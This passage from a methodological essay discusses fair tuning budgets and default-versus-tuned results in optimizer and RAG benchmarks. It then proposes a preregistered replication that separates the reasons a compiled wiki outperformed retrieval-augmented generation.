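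The scores of the two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 differed by 0.127, more than twice the winner's lead over the runner-up. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues attribute this to differences in running time between the two frameworks. So even a competition with fixed hardware and tuning rules compares particular implementations. The changes in rank under easier targets show another limit, which is that an entry that narrowly misses a target gets the same zero as one that never comes close. But easier targets affect tasks unevenly, cutting the earlier baseline's time to 5% of the original on one task and only to about 75% on the language model.

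### Objections to equal budgets

Careful tuning is expensive. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. RAG pipelines are usually much cheaper to tune, and Strand and colleagues paid less than $3 for ten trials. Tuning costs more when a competing system must rebuild a graph or wiki for each trial. Cochran's wiki took about seven hours to compile, so ten versions would take about 70 hours. Researchers can spend the same amount of money tuning each system instead of running the same number of trials, or tune only the settings that don't require a rebuild. They then need to report how many versions they built, because a lead or a deficit might disappear if they built more.

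Giving each method the same number of trials also doesn't guarantee equal tuning effort. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers and classed 1% of the DiLoCo configurations as failures, compared with 70% for NAdamW. They conclude that DiLoCo is the most robust. But their search covered only about a threefold range of DiLoCo's main learning rate, compared with a 500-fold range for NAdamW. Somebody had already narrowed DiLoCo's range, so its low failure rate may reflect that earlier work as much as the optimizer.

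*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines fairness as a comparable opportunity to perform well, not necessarily identical settings. A protocol can ask each developer to supply a search space that suits the budget and require them to publish it. But Dahl and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to measure the tuning that goes into developing a method, so they recommend testing on new tasks, where tuning to the old ones is less likely to help.

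Many users never tune anything and may care more about default performance, which is a reason to report both default and tuned results. In the same 100-configuration experiment, the best single configuration of NAdamW averaged 0.989 over the nine tasks and Muon's averaged 0.927, where higher means faster. With the best configuration for each task, Muon led by 1.973 to 1.509, so a user would choose Muon over NAdamW only if they could tune for each task. The researchers picked each single configuration after seeing its results on all nine tasks, so even these are not true defaults. A default result should come from settings that the developers published before the test.

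A critic can always ask for a stronger baseline, so a researcher can set a stopping rule before the test, such as using the best pipeline found within a stated budget, plus one with the suspected advantage. The conclusion then applies only to those baselines, and some other retrieval pipeline might match the competing architecture. Publishing the questions, answers and judging prompts lets a critic add the missing baseline without repeating the whole study, much as Cochran added decomposition to his own.

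### A replication of the wiki comparison

Cochran's study could not separate four explanations for the wiki's lead over single-round RAG: compiling the papers, splitting up the question, writing longer answers, and using more computation. He tested three of the six possible combinations of source and search method. A replication could test all six.

| | Original papers | Compiled wiki |
|---|---|---|
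| One search | Cochran's first pipeline | New |
| Decomposition | Cochran's second pipeline | New |
| Browsing agent | New | Cochran's wiki |

A seventh arm would run one search on the original papers, write several drafts from the same passages, and merge them. It would use as many tokens as decomposition, about 38,000 per question, without any sub-questions.

All arms would use the same papers, answering model and judges, with these further controls:

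- **Text:** each system selects up to 2,500 tokens of excerpts in one version and 13,000 in another, or roughly five and 25 of Cochran's chunks. The agents save excerpts as they browse.
- **Writing:** a fresh call to the answering model sees only the question and the excerpts. It writes continuous prose with citations, once in about 400 words and once in about 700, close to the averages for single-round RAG and the wiki.
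- **Computation:** no arm may use more than 38,000 tokens per question, except that the agents also run with a limit of 127,000, the wiki's original average. The researchers report the tokens actually used.
- **Tuning:** each arm gets ten configurations on separate development questions. A team that favours wikis prepares the wiki arms and a retrieval team prepares the others, and both freeze their work before seeing the test questions.

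The test needs far more than four synthesis questions. The wiki's lead on those four had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, or 28% of the scale's range. With the same relative spread, 100 questions would give a 95% interval of about ±5.6 percentage points. This rough estimate suggests that a registered threshold of 10 percentage points would be practical.

Scores from 1 to 10 would again risk a ceiling effect. Before any system runs, experts could instead list the connections between papers that a good answer should make. An answer's score would be the percentage of these connections that it states correctly. Two language models could mark the answers, and people could check a sample from every arm.

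The researchers would first run Cochran's three original systems unchanged on the new questions. If the large gap doesn't reappear, there is nothing to explain. If it does, each explanation has a result that would support it, provided the paired interval also excludes zero.

| Explanation | Result that would count for it |
|---|---|
| Compilation | The wiki scores at least 10 points above the papers with the same search method, text limit, token limit and answer length |
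| Query decomposition | On the papers, decomposition scores at least 10 points above both one search and the merged drafts, with 13,000 tokens of excerpts each |
| More retrieved text | One search gains at least 10 points when its excerpts increase from 2,500 tokens to 13,000 |
| Answer length | Answers from the same excerpts score at least 10 points higher at 700 words than at 400 |
| Computation | Merging drafts adds at least 10 points to one search, or the agents lose at least 10 when their limit falls to 38,000 tokens |

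More than one of these results could occur. Their sizes need not add up to the original gap, because decomposition and compilation may help with the same questions. If the wiki does better only when an agent browses it, the benefit probably comes from its links and page structure, since the other two methods search the same text.

There is already some evidence that structure matters. When Ming and colleagues removed the wiki structure from their system, its three reported scores fell from 0.839, 0.739 and 0.911 to 0.778, 0.669 and 0.844. The complete system also scored 8.9 points higher than HippoRAG 2 on questions that drew on the most documents, but 2.3 points lower on single-document questions. The replication should therefore add about 50 single-fact questions and report their results separately.

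The model calls for 150 questions would cost roughly $4,000 at the rate Cochran paid for his single-round run, about $2 for 78,000 tokens. Paying experts to list the connections might well cost more.

The design can't equalise the resources spent on preparation, which in Cochran's study were far greater for the wiki than for the RAG index. If the wiki column scores higher, compiling helped, but spending the same resources on preparing the original papers in another way might have helped as much. Requiring the agents to save excerpts may also worsen their performance, which the unchanged run of Cochran's wiki would help to detect. The result would still cover only one wiki, written by one model from 24 papers, until somebody repeats the grid with another collection and another compiling model.
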